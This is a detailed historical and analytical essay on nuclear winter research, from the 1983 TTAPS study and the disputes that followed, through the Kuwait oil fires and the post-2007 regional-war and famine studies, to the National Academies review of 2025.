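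The result of the simulated 100-megaton attack surprised the team most. In this scenario, a thousand small bombs exploded over city centres, using less than 1% of the world's arsenals, and caused cold almost as severe as in the baseline case. Average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere again fell to a few percent of normal. Sagan told Parade's readers that the threshold for nuclear winter was "very low", and in Foreign Affairs he put it very roughly at a few hundred explosions over cities.

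Levi and Rothman looked at how such a small war could make about 60% as much smoke as the baseline war. At 250 km² per megaton, it burned about 25,000 km² of city centre. The baseline war burned nearly every large city in the developed world, but the centres of those cities covered only 12,000 km² in that calculation. For the smaller war, the modelling team had doubled the share of a city that counts as its centre, doubled the fuel there, and more than doubled the smoke left from each ton of fuel. These changes raised the smoke nearly tenfold, from about 14 Tg to about 135 Tg. At 2 square metres per gram, 14 Tg lets 90% of overhead sunlight through and 135 Tg lets 35% through.

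There was some justification for this. The bombs in this case fall only where buildings are densest, and Pittock and colleagues agreed that burning a hundred large city centres completely could, within the uncertainties, produce about as much smoke as the baseline. But 200 kg of fuel per square metre is the top of Levi and Rothman's range for city centres, and the case also depends on several other high values. (Sagan's article gives the fuel as 100 kg, which would produce only about 80 Tg.) The case is better evidence that a small war could cause a nuclear winter than that it would. Sagan nevertheless listed it among the "nominal" cases, which he defined as those with the most probable values.

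Levi and Rothman estimated that the war would burn a tenth of the urban area of about a thousand cities, where more than 500 million people lived.

The team acknowledged in their abstract that the results were imprecise because of the range of possible wars and poorly known physical values. Sagan wrote that the calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications". The team simulated several dozen wars and varied each important number, which is more than many modellers did at the time. But such caveats are easily lost when others cite a result. The 100-megaton case was an experiment with unusually high values, and people soon cited it in debates as the point at which nuclear winter begins.

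### A Sunday magazine before the journal

The team circulated an early version of their work in the spring of 1983. Almost a hundred scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April to examine it and discuss the biological effects. The public heard about it at the end of October, when Sagan's article appeared in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. A two-day conference opened at a Washington hotel on 31 October, with a discussion between American and Soviet scientists over a link to Moscow. *Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, more than seven weeks after the conference opened.

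The American Institute of Physics history says the scientists did the work mainly for the public and announced it explicitly to promote arms control. An editor's note to *The long term biological consequences of nuclear war*, a comment by one of the biologists involved, called the Washington conference a "media event". Reason, a magazine sceptical of the theory, reported in 1985 that the American invasion of Grenada just beforehand had helped the publicity, because restrictions on covering the invasion sent reporters home looking for another story.

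The seven-week delay was shorter than the two years that readers of *The Limits to Growth* waited for World3's equations. But millions of people had already received the paper's conclusions and a call to action before outside scientists could read it in full.

The work had received more checking than this order suggests. Sagan told Parade's readers that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinized it and that only "points of detail" were still in dispute. In Foreign Affairs he mentioned half a dozen confirming calculations, and similar conclusions from a National Academy panel whose report was not yet out. These checks were much stronger for the atmospheric effects than for the amount of smoke. Several two- and three-dimensional climate models gave results reasonably consistent with TTAPS, but Levi and Rothman noted that all of them started with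 about as much soot or more, so their agreement was little evidence that a war would produce that much. Reviewers could check the team's arithmetic on burning cities but had no better measurements to compare it with.

The same issue of *Science* carried a companion paper, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* (Ehrlich, Harwell and colleagues, 1983), by twenty biologists and other scientists, including Sagan. They wrote that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that extinction of the species "cannot be excluded", and they presented this as the consensus of the meeting. Their claim about extinction is weaker than Sagan's "real possibility" in Parade, and they gave no probability for it. Besides the estimates of how bombs would change the temperature, it depended on estimates of how cold and darkness would kill crops and how many people would die as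 a result. Sagan acknowledged that nobody had tested the combined effects of cold, darkness, radiation and toxic smoke on living things, even in an aquarium.

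## The nuclear winter dispute of 1984 to 1991

The TTAPS team had calculated temperatures for a single column of air on a planet without oceans. Over the next three years, other groups repeated the calculation with winds, oceans and seasons and predicted milder, less even cooling, but the amount of smoke remained as uncertain as before.

### The first three-dimensional runs

A three-dimensional climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes by latitude, longitude and height, and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. In 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences used one to simulate the effects of a nuclear war. Forty days after the simulated war, temperatures had fallen by 15 to more than 40 °C over much of the globe, most severely in Afghanistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Sagan, who cited these results in Foreign Affairs, called the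 simulation "still very crude". Michael MacCracken of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, used simpler models and also predicted a drop of tens of degrees.

In *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, a review for the US Air Force, Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988) were surprised that these results agreed so well with TTAPS, given the long chain of poorly known factors involved. They attributed the agreement mostly to shared assumptions. The groups used similar figures for the soot, and all of them skipped the first few days, when separate plumes would be merging and running into rain clouds. Each model also contained so much smoke that errors in the amount hardly affected the results.

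Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published a more detailed three-dimensional study in *Nature* in March 1984. They put a fixed layer of smoke over the northern mid-latitudes and kept the sea at its normal temperature. In summer, continental interiors cooled sharply within days, while coasts stayed milder. The effect was smaller in winter. The winds also changed in ways that would have carried smoke upwards and towards the equator, but the model kept the smoke in place.

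Thompson and a group under Robert Malone at the Los Alamos laboratory then built models in which winds could carry the smoke and rain could remove it. These runs showed the importance of self-lofting, in which sunlight heats dark smoke, the smoke heats the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the smoke with it, sometimes above the height at which rain forms. Muench and colleagues calculate that the air at 10 km normally loses about 8% of its soot a day, compared with 60% in the lowest kilometre.

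### Two large assessments

In early 1983, months before the public heard of nuclear winter, the US Department of Defense asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, for a study. The committee of 18 included Turco, Toon and Birks, as well as two retired vice admirals. *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), the committee's report, gave a figure of 180 Tg of smoke for its baseline war and a plausible range of 20 to 650 Tg.

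At the 2 square metres per gram that TTAPS used, 20 Tg would let through 85% of overhead sunlight, the baseline amount 24%, and 650 Tg less than 1%. The committee called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and thought an outcome worse than its baseline was about as likely as a milder one. Frank Press, the Council's chairman, wrote in the foreword that much of the basic information "simply does not exist" and that readers should treat the report as an interim statement.

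Joyce Penner of Livermore reached a similar conclusion in *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986). She found that researchers could predict either fairly minor or massive effects on the climate, depending on which published values for the smoke they used. So by then the main disagreement was clearly about the smoke, and settling it would take better data on burning cities.

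The other assessment came from SCOPE, an environmental committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries worked on it for three years, according to Thomas Malone in The Scientist. The first of its two volumes was the review by Pittock and colleagues that described the fires at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. SCOPE's *Executive Summary* of that volume estimated that 50 to 150 Tg of smoke would remain after the first rain. About 30 Tg of it would be pure black carbon, enough to cut sunlight over the northern mid-latitudes by at least 90%. Spread evenly over the 112 million km² between 30° and 70° north, 30 Tg is 0.27 grams per square metre. Very pure soot has an absorbing area of about 10 square metres per gram, so the optical depth is 2.7 and 7% of the light gets through, which is consistent with the estimate.

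The SCOPE scientists expected land under dense patches of smoke to cool by 20 to 40 °C within days if the war came between spring and early autumn. Average summer temperatures in the mid-latitudes might fall to those of autumn or early winter for several weeks. After a winter war, conditions in many places might be no worse than a severe winter. But smoke that rose high enough could stay up for a year or more, cool the world by several degrees and weaken the summer monsoon, which brings most of the rain to much of Asia and Africa.

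A few degrees would matter because crops are much more sensitive to cold than people are. Sagan had written that cooling of 1 °C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that 12 to 15 °C would end wheat and corn production in the United States. According to Brian Martin's 1988 study of the dispute, the main conclusion of SCOPE's second volume, on farming and ecosystems, was that more people might die in countries outside the war, mostly from starvation, than in the countries at war.

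This conclusion was less vulnerable to the new climate results than the 1983 picture of frozen continents, because it did not require extreme cold. It depended more on how people would respond. Martin had complained that the biologists who wrote alongside TTAPS ignored ways to stretch the food supply. Rich countries, for example, could eat the grain they feed to animals, and poor ones could grow food instead of export crops. A famine estimate has to include an assumption about such responses that a climate model cannot supply.

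### From winter to "nuclear fall"

In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in Foreign Affairs, Thompson and Schneider (1986) wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They had done some of the early work, so nobody could dismiss them as outsiders. In their new runs, a July war cooled the land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of roughly 10 to 15 °C, about a third of the TTAPS figure. They suggested "nuclear fall" as a better name. Martin notes that they resisted the interpretation that their work had refuted the basic theory.

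| Calculation | Season of the war | Fall in land temperature |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | None (yearly average) | 30–40 °C |
| MacCracken, 1983 | None (yearly average) | 30–60 °C in mid-continent |
| Aleksandrov, 1983 | None (yearly average) | 20–40 °C in mid-continent |
| SCOPE | Spring to early autumn | 20–40 °C under dense smoke |
| Thompson and Schneider | July | Roughly 10–15 °C on average |

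Some of the differences in the table come from what each group chose to report. The SCOPE figure is for the coldest places in the first days, while Thompson and Schneider's is an average over a wide band of land. The other differences come mainly from four mechanisms, which do not all work in the same direction.

Because the ocean stores so much heat, the sea surface would cool by only a few degrees in the first months of a nuclear winter. Winds would carry mild sea air over the land, an effect that a three-dimensional model includes but a single-column model cannot.

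SCOPE's scientists assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50% of the smoke on the first day, but called this a major uncertainty. Muench and colleagues tested the assumption with five detailed simulations of the clouds above a burning city, and in most of them rain removed less than 5% of the smoke. If that is right, and SCOPE's models removed 40%, a real war would leave about 1.6 times as much smoke as SCOPE assumed.

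A nuclear war in summer would cool the northern continents much more than one in winter. Smoke cools the land by blocking sunlight, and these continents receive far more sunlight in July than in January.

Strong summer sun also lifts the smoke higher, where it lasts longer, an effect called **self-lofting**. The SCOPE scientists thought this could extend the smoke's life from days to several months or more. Self-lofting therefore prolongs the cooling more than it deepens it.

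Muench and colleagues concluded that the later studies showed less cooling than the early ones for the same amount of soot. In the better models, the likely cooling was milder but possibly longer. This improved the outlook for surviving the first month more than the outlook for the next harvest.

### The threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads

For policy, the most important number in Sagan's Foreign Affairs article was the threshold for a climatic catastrophe, which he put "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 18,000 strategic warheads at the time. Sagan wrote that extra smoke or dust would have only minor effects below the threshold, but that the effects would increase rapidly above it.

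He concluded that the world should cut its strategic arsenals by more than 90%, to a level at which no accident or act of madness could set off the catastrophe. He also concluded that a surprise attack on the other side's missiles and bases would take at least 2,200 warheads, so the attacker would destroy itself even if nobody fired back. He warned that his threshold range applied only to the mix of weapons in the arsenals of the time, and that cautious governments should assume a threshold below 500.

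Thompson and Schneider objected that the climate models showed effects growing gradually with the amount of smoke, with no sharp threshold. The formula for optical depth supports their objection. At 2 square metres per gram, the first 50 Tg of smoke removes 32% of the direct sunlight, the next 50 Tg removes another 22% of the original light, and the 50 Tg after that removes another 15%. Each addition removes less light than the one before, which is the opposite of a threshold. Sagan put the threshold at about 100 Tg of smoke, but that amount has already removed more than half of the light.

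A threshold could still arise in other ways. A crop may survive at 1 °C and die at −1 °C. Thicker smoke also absorbs more heat, which may make it rise higher and last longer. But different crops in different regions would reach their limits at different amounts of smoke, so the damage worldwide would probably increase gradually.

Counting warheads is also a problem because the amount of smoke depends on where they fall. In one TTAPS run, 1,000 small bombs on city centres caused severe cold. In another, the team assumed that 2,250 larger bombs on military targets would light no fires. According to SCOPE, fewer than a hundred of the largest urban areas hold 25 to 30% of the burnable material in the developed world. A country with 500 warheads, the bottom of Sagan's range, could hit each of those cities five times, so even that arsenal might not be safe. An attack with 2,000 warheads on remote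 missile silos might produce little smoke.

Sagan knew that targets mattered, but he counted weapons because governments can verify the number of missiles much more easily than where they are aimed. He considered a treaty that would forbid attacks on cities, and pointed out that someone could change a missile's target coordinates an hour after inspectors checked them. That is a sensible argument for large cuts, but it would have worked as well without a threshold, because fewer weapons would mean less smoke in the worst case, wherever the danger began.

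### The critics and the replies

Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and establish the Livermore laboratory, argued in *Nature* in 1984 that scientists knew too little about the smoke to predict a severe change in climate. He thought large fires would draw in moist air, and that its water would condense and wash out much of the smoke. He did not rule out nuclear winter. Sagan had opened his *Foreign Affairs* article with Teller's 1947 warning that a future atomic war might "endanger the survival of man".

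Teller was right about the uncertainty, and the National Research Council's wide range for the smoke soon confirmed it. The evidence on rain was less favourable to him, since the Air Force simulations found that clouds above a fire removed very little smoke. But these results were not measurements either, and the SCOPE scientists still described the share of smoke that rain would remove as unknown.

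Other critics objected to how the scientists had behaved. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". George Rathjens of MIT, whom Sagan had thanked for his comments on the *Foreign Affairs* article, called it "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post hostile to the theory, quotes both.

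Martin thought both sides selected their evidence, and he gives examples. The TTAPS paper mentioned the warming effect of the oceans in the text, but its abstract and tables highlighted results for a planet without oceans. The biologists then applied those results to the whole globe and used a 10,000-megaton war as their main case. TTAPS also chose wars that differed greatly in size but produced fairly similar amounts of soot, which made nuclear winter look almost inevitable. According to MacCracken, an early draft had used a 10,000-megaton baseline. The team then corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke density and halved the size of the war, and the two changes cancelled out.

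None of this proves bad faith. A 5,000-megaton war was a common assumption at the time, and reviewers had caught the error that was corrected. But several choices favoured a severe result, and the team were campaigning on it.

In 1986 Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, accused the nuclear winter team of political motives. Writing in *The National Interest*, with a shorter version in the *Wall Street Journal*, he called the theory "worst-case analysis run amok" and the publicity "the advertising of mere conjecture as hard fact". He said the peace movement had driven the research and that the team had avoided proper peer review. He also complained that the *Science* paper left out 136 pages of data and referred readers to a document "in preparation".

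The team defended their peer review and pointed to other studies that had confirmed their work. Turco also attacked Seitz personally, calling him a "stock investment consultant" who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper. Martin found this description wrong on at least some points. The team should have given a better answer to the complaint about missing data, because readers cannot check a model without its inputs.

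The critics' own weakness, as Martin observed, was that they mostly pointed out problems in existing models instead of building alternatives. They expected the scientists to show that a nuclear winter was likely, while the scientists thought it was enough to show that one was possible. The American Institute of Physics history illustrates this difference with a story from 1939, when the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were wondering whether a nuclear chain reaction could work. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, but Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions.

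Both positions are reasonable, but they require different estimates. A government insuring against disaster needs to know how bad the plausible worst case is, while someone comparing policies also needs to know how likely it is. TTAPS had described several of their cases as the most probable, so critics could fairly expect them to support claims about likelihood as well as severity.

In January 1990, the five TTAPS scientists published a reappraisal of their work, *Climate and Smoke*, in *Science*. They now relied on three-dimensional models and reported cooling of roughly 20 °C in the mid-latitudes after a July war and only a few degrees after a winter one. They presented this as support for the original theory, though the cooling was considerably less than their earlier estimate of an average of 30 to 40 °C in any season.

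One of their changes had the opposite effect. Hobbs and Radke explain in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* that earlier studies had generally assumed that rain would remove half the smoke immediately. The 1990 paper reduced that to between 10 and 25%, which leaves 1.5 to 1.8 times as much smoke in the air. The change was defensible because the Air Force simulations had also suggested that rain would remove less. But the result still depended heavily on a number that nobody had measured in a burning city.

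### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991 an American-led coalition was fighting to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Iraq had threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells. When the first fires started, Sagan said on the television programme Nightline that the effects would be "very similar to the explosion of the Indonesian volcano Tambora in 1815". That eruption had caused a "year without a summer", with crop failures in Europe and North America. Discover (1992) quotes him as saying that the same seemed "to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

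Eight days later, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) gave a more careful version. It described a calculation in which all 363 of Kuwait's productive wells burned and the smoke lofted itself, covering South Asia and perhaps 20 to 40% of the hemisphere. The article said that nobody could be certain of this, but called the danger likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

Other forecasters disagreed before the outcome was known. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a California think tank, expected most of the smoke to rise only about 3 km. British and German teams predicted local cooling and a normal monsoon. MacCracken thought the worst plausible fires would make a cloud about as bad as the air at Los Angeles airport on a bad day, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*.

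The forecast failed even though the retreating Iraqi army set fire to 610 wells and other oil facilities. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke measured the smoke from two aircraft in May and June. Only about 10% of the sunlight got through the thickest parts of the plume. Temperatures in Kuwait were at times about 11 °C below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the smoke never rose above 6 km, less than half the height at which the stratosphere begins there, and rain and clouds probably removed it within days. The monsoon came, and the effects on the rest of the world were insignificant.

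Hobbs and Radke found several reasons. The fires burned efficiently and made about a twentieth as much soot as some worst-case predictions. Salt water came up the wells with the oil, and the salt turned some plumes white, so the smoke was paler than expected and absorbed less heat. The heat it did absorb lifted it a little, but stable layers of air low over the Gulf stopped it from rising far. The particles also attracted water, although the modellers had expected oily smoke to repel it.

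The Kuwait fires were a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole. They released about 3,400 tons of soot a day. If soot stayed up for five days, about 17,000 tons were in the air at any time, compared with the 30 million tons of black carbon in the SCOPE estimate. The wells also burned as hundreds of separate fires over several months. In a nuclear war, single fires might cover hundreds of square kilometres, all within a few days, and their heat could drive smoke much higher. Nor could the oil fires be used to estimate how much fuel a city contains or how much of it would burn.

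Measurements of the oil fires did test some of the inputs. The 1990 TTAPS paper assumed that burning oil and similar materials turn 3 to 10% of their mass into soot, with an average of 6%. The oil wells produced at most 0.6%. Pools of burning oil are a closer match for a bombed refinery, and the two that Hobbs and Radke measured produced 1.6% and 2.8%. Petroleum materials supplied 34% of all the soot in the 1990 calculations. If their true figure is 2.2%, the average of the two pools, instead of 6%, the total falls by about a fifth, which is much less than the uncertainty that already existed.

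The Kuwait oil fires also did not disprove self-lofting, because their smoke was pale, thin and trapped near the ground. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* reports that scientists later observed smoke from Canadian wildfires lofting itself in the stratosphere.

Turco later said that comparisons with nuclear winter had been "irrelevant", because the Kuwait fires produced less than 1% as much smoke. He had a point about the scale, but he had made his forecast with the methods he used for nuclear winter. The theory's best-known advocate had also made a prediction on national television that anyone could check within a year. Most people cannot judge an estimate of urban fuel loads, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to how well the same scientists had predicted an outcome that could be checked.

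The way the forecast reached the public made the damage worse. Sagan spoke on Nightline for about two minutes. Turco complained that qualifications disappear on television and "you get saddled with one prediction". He was right, but "in the cards" was Sagan's own phrase. Discover later asked whether anyone should listen to climate modellers about global warming. That was unfair to the British and German teams, whose more detailed models had roughly predicted what happened.

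Nuclear winter research had almost stopped by the end of 1991. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War and only partly to the mixing of science with politics. Many people who had followed the subject in the news probably heard nothing more about it for fifteen years after the failed Kuwait forecast.

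## Nuclear winter research since 2007

Nuclear winter research resumed with a much smaller war than the ones TTAPS had studied. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated a war in which two countries each drop 50 Hiroshima-size bombs on the other's largest cities. Together, the bombs have about one three-thousandth of the explosive power in the TTAPS baseline. The team included Toon and Turco from the TTAPS group, and Stenchikov, who had helped run the Soviet simulation of 1983.

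### A hundred small bombs

A companion study led by Toon supplied the smoke estimate, using a method that Hess (2020) explains in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*. Toon's group assumed that each bomb would burn 13 km², as at Hiroshima. They estimated the fuel in that area from the number of people living there, using half the per-person figure for rich countries. They concluded that 1 to 5 Tg of soot would reach the upper troposphere after the first rain had removed some of it. Robock and colleagues used 5 Tg, the top of that range, as their standard case.

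The researchers put the soot into one column of air over Pakistan in a NASA climate model with a full ocean, and ran the model three times for ten simulated years each. Sunlight heated the soot and lifted it almost to the top of the stratosphere, where it lasted much longer than anyone had calculated in the 1980s. The older models had either fixed the smoke's height or stopped too low to let it rise that far. In the new runs, the soot took six years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, compared with one year for volcanic haze. At those rates, 43% of the soot but less than 1% of the volcanic haze would remain after five years.

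The dimming is slight but lasts for years. Spread over the whole globe, 5 Tg of soot comes to about a hundredth of a gram per square metre. In the team's model, each gram absorbed as much light as a black disc of 6.2 square metres, which gives an optical depth of 0.06 and blocks about 6% of overhead sunlight. The modelled world cooled by an average of 1.25 °C for several years and was still 0.5 °C cooler after a decade, and rainfall fell by about 10%. Many grain-growing regions of North America and Eurasia cooled by several degrees in the first summer after the war, while parts of northern Eurasia had milder winters because the winds changed.

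The NASA model had correctly reproduced how long volcanic particles stay in the stratosphere, which was a relevant test. But volcanic particles mostly reflect sunlight and hardly lift themselves, so the test barely covered the self-lofting that produced the six-year lifetime.

Mills and colleagues repeated the 5 Tg case in 2014 with a different climate model and found the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years. According to Hess, they also found that frosts would shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years, and that the ozone layer would thin by 20 to 50% over populated areas. By 2019 Toon and others were modelling a larger war, in which India uses 100 weapons on population centres and Pakistan 150. They estimated 16 to 36 Tg of soot and 40 to 125 million deaths, not counting deaths from any famine.

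### The 150 Tg case and the famine estimates

Researchers usually assume that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 Tg of soot. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) compared an older run of the NASA model with a newer model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. The newer model extended to an altitude of 140 km, had detailed ozone chemistry, and let soot particles stick together and grow. Larger particles fall out sooner, so the smoke cleared faster than in the older run. The global average temperature still fell by more than 8 °C in both models.

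Both models started with 150 Tg of soot high in the atmosphere. Their agreement is good evidence about how the climate would respond to that much soot but, as in the 1980s, no evidence that a war would put it there.

Xia and colleagues (2022) extended the calculation to food. They took the climate results for wars producing between 5 and 150 Tg, and fed them into models of crops, fisheries and livestock. The Nation (2025) quotes their finding that "more than 5 billion" people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, give a figure of about 6 billion for the 150 Tg case and explain what it assumes:

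- International trade stops.
- People waste no food and eat their stored food in the first months.
- They eat half the livestock in the first year, and afterwards eat the crops that would have fed the other half.
- Each country gives a full ration to as many people as it can, and everyone else counts as starving.

Some of these assumptions raise the death toll and others lower it. The assumption about trade can matter as much as the weather. Suppose two countries of equal size grow 130% and 70% of the food their people need. If they trade, nobody has to starve, but without trade the second can feed only 70% of its people. Another group, led by Jonas Jägermeyr, calculated that 5 Tg would cut the world's production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. Robock, Xia and Mian write that famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people after a smaller war. A 12% drop in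 production would probably threaten that many people only if there were also a good deal of hoarding.

The 150 Tg result is less sensitive to such choices, because there would be much less food to share. The estimates also leave out fallout and the loss of fertilizer, seed, transport and labour, so Robock and colleagues think they are probably too low.

### Los Alamos simulates the fire

All these studies began with soot already high in the air. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to calculate how it would get there in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke for the same war of 100 small bombs before running a climate model.

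The Los Alamos team's simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than the 5 Tg in the simulations by Mills and colleagues, but most of it stayed below 9 km. According to Hess, 78% of that soot rained out within two months. If the 78% applied to all 3.7 Tg, about 0.8 Tg would be left. In the Mills simulations, 60 to 70% of the soot, or 3 to 3.5 Tg, reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. The Los Alamos team found effects on global temperature only in the first five years, and much smaller ones than in earlier work. They concluded that significant global cooling after the war they simulated was "highly unlikely".

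They also put 5 Tg of soot into their own climate model at the height the other group had used, and got results similar to those of the earlier studies. This shows that the disagreement comes from the amount and height of the soot (the source term) rather than from the climate calculation. It does not prove the model right, because both groups used versions of the same one.

The two soot totals are also similar for different reasons. The Los Alamos team modelled a "generic suburb" of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than Toon estimates for a South Asian city centre. They assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which they describe as an upper bound. The other group assumed far more fuel, only a small part of which became soot.

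### The comment, the reply and a third laboratory

Robock, Toon and Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos study in 2019. They mainly objected that the simulated fire was not a firestorm, which sends smoke highest and which they considered the worst case. Hess lists the conditions for a firestorm that researchers derived from the Second World War: a burning area of at least 1.3 km², half the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second, and at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre. The critics calculated that the Atlanta suburb had 1.4 kg per square metre in the area that a Hiroshima-size bomb would burn, and 9.1 kg per square metre over the whole modelled area.

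They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, although the fires at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours. Another objection was that it used dry, stable air. In moist air, water condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of moisture needed more research. They argued that a firestorm was unlikely in India or Pakistan anyway, because concrete buildings burn poorly and collapse into rubble that smothers the flames. They defended the simulation's short duration by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes from the first, intense burning of light materials such as paper.

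They also ran the fire model with more fuel. Raising the fuel from 10 to 40 kg per square metre doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 kg multiplied the soot by about six. The extra fuel had a diminishing effect because the fire ran short of oxygen. A sixfold increase would raise the soot from 3.7 Tg to about 22 Tg, but the team thought their assumption about carbon overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100, which would reduce the total to between 0.2 and 2.2 Tg.

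This is a serious argument, but it depends on the simulation's 40-minute limit. Using 72 times the fuel produced only six times the soot, so the share of fuel that became soot fell to a twelfth of its earlier value. Much of the remaining fuel might burn over the following hours. That later smoke would have little effect on the climate if it stayed low, as the Los Alamos team expected, but if a firestorm kept drawing it upwards, the simulation missed most of the soot.

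A year later, Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Livermore, the other weapons laboratory, published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual plumes in a weather model and passed the soot to a global climate model. When the fires burned 10 kg of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the air and had no effect on the global climate. When 100 fires burned 160 kg per square metre at the same time, like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. ZME Science reports the cooling as 1 to 1.5 °C, close to the 2007 result. The cooling lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

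| | Mills and colleagues | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | 126–945 kg in the 50 main target cities | About 10 kg, with later tests up to 720 kg | 10 kg or 160 kg |
| Firestorm | Assumed | None | Assumed in the 160 kg case |
| Height of the soot | Set at about 9–13.5 km | Calculated, mostly below 9 km | Calculated, in the stratosphere only with 160 kg |
| Moisture | Rain removes a fixed 20% | Dry air during the fire | Varied with the weather |
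| Effect on climate | Cooling for more than a decade | Small, under five years | None with 10 kg, about four years with 160 kg |

### What the gap depends on

Fuel load explains most of the difference in the table. The Livermore study suggests that a climate effect begins at a fuel load between 10 and 160 kg per square metre. The Atlanta suburb is at the bottom of that range, and nearly all of Toon's estimates for South Asian cities are near its top or above it.

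Those estimates may be too high. For 5 Tg of soot to remain after rain removes 20%, the fires must produce 6.25 Tg, or 4.8 kg per square metre over the 1,300 million square metres that burn. If 2% of the fuel becomes soot, that takes 240 kg of fuel per square metre, which is above the range that Levi and Rothman gave for city centres in 1985. But Hess cites estimates of 120 to 470 kg for built-up blocks in Hamburg, where a firestorm did occur. Researchers could estimate the fuel load more precisely by surveying buildings in Karachi or Delhi, which doesn't require a climate model.

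**Firestorm formation** is harder to settle. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima, with its largely wooden buildings, caused a firestorm. Nagasaki burned without one, probably because of its hills. Reisner also reported in 2019 that Los Alamos simulations had failed to produce a firestorm in Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton bomb. But the model did not yet include the heat from condensing water, and its developers were still testing it against other fire models and field data.

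Moisture can form clouds that lift the smoke higher, but those clouds may also rain it out. Mills and colleagues assumed that rain would remove 20% of the smoke, a figure based on laboratory work and wildfires. The Los Alamos team thought the true loss could be greater, but could not test this because their fire simulation left out moisture.

Lofting matters more over South Asia than over Europe because the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 km above India and Pakistan, compared with about 11 km above Hamburg. Smoke released at 13 km over South Asia still has several kilometres to climb, and only sunlight can lift it that far. Sunlight has lifted smoke from Canadian wildfires in this way, and satellites could still see some of the smoke from August 2017 eight months later, according to Discover. But researchers cannot infer from forest fires how much smoke a burning concrete city would produce.

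### The National Academies study of 2025

In 2021 Congress ordered a new review of the whole subject, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee first examined classified computer modelling of the source term, then reviewed the open research. It divided the problem into a chain of six steps: the war and its weapons, the fires, the rise and spread of the smoke, the physical climate, ecosystems, and society.

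The committee proposed four scenarios for future modellers to use: a large war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a moderate war with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation. The National Academies note that the 1985 study assumed 25,100 weapons. Arsenals have shrunk since then, and the new committee also assumed that countries would hold back half of their weapons.

The committee did no modelling and did not estimate the effects of any of the four war scenarios. Unlike its 1985 predecessor, it gave no range for the amount of smoke. Its instructions also excluded radioactive fallout, the omission that Solomon criticised. The committee listed what a government would need to find out before it could know how bad a 400-warhead war would be.

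The committee's reason was that each step adds its own uncertainty to that of the steps before it. The National Academies regard climate simulations as relatively robust, and the fires and human behaviour as much less well understood. They call it a paradox that policymakers most need answers where uncertainty is largest.

The claim that uncertainty only grows along the chain is a little too strong, because once the smoke is thick, even a large error in its amount makes little difference to the darkness. The TTAPS calculation had the same feature, and the committee acknowledges it in its section on climate. Uncertainty about smoke therefore matters most for small and medium wars, unless the Los Alamos team are right that very little soot rises high enough even in a large one.

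The National Academies' main recommendation was a set of model comparison projects, in which several groups run different models with the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Each step would have its own comparison. The fire modellers, for example, would agree on a low and a high figure for soot, and every climate group would then run both. This would show how much of the disagreement came from the fire models and how much from the climate models. The Los Alamos team did a small version of this when it ran a simulation with the other group's figure of 5 Tg of soot.

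Such projects cannot correct a poor guess about fuel in cities if every fire model uses it. The committee also asked for better maps of urban fuel and new measurements of smoke. It did not rank its recommendations, although it called their number "daunting".

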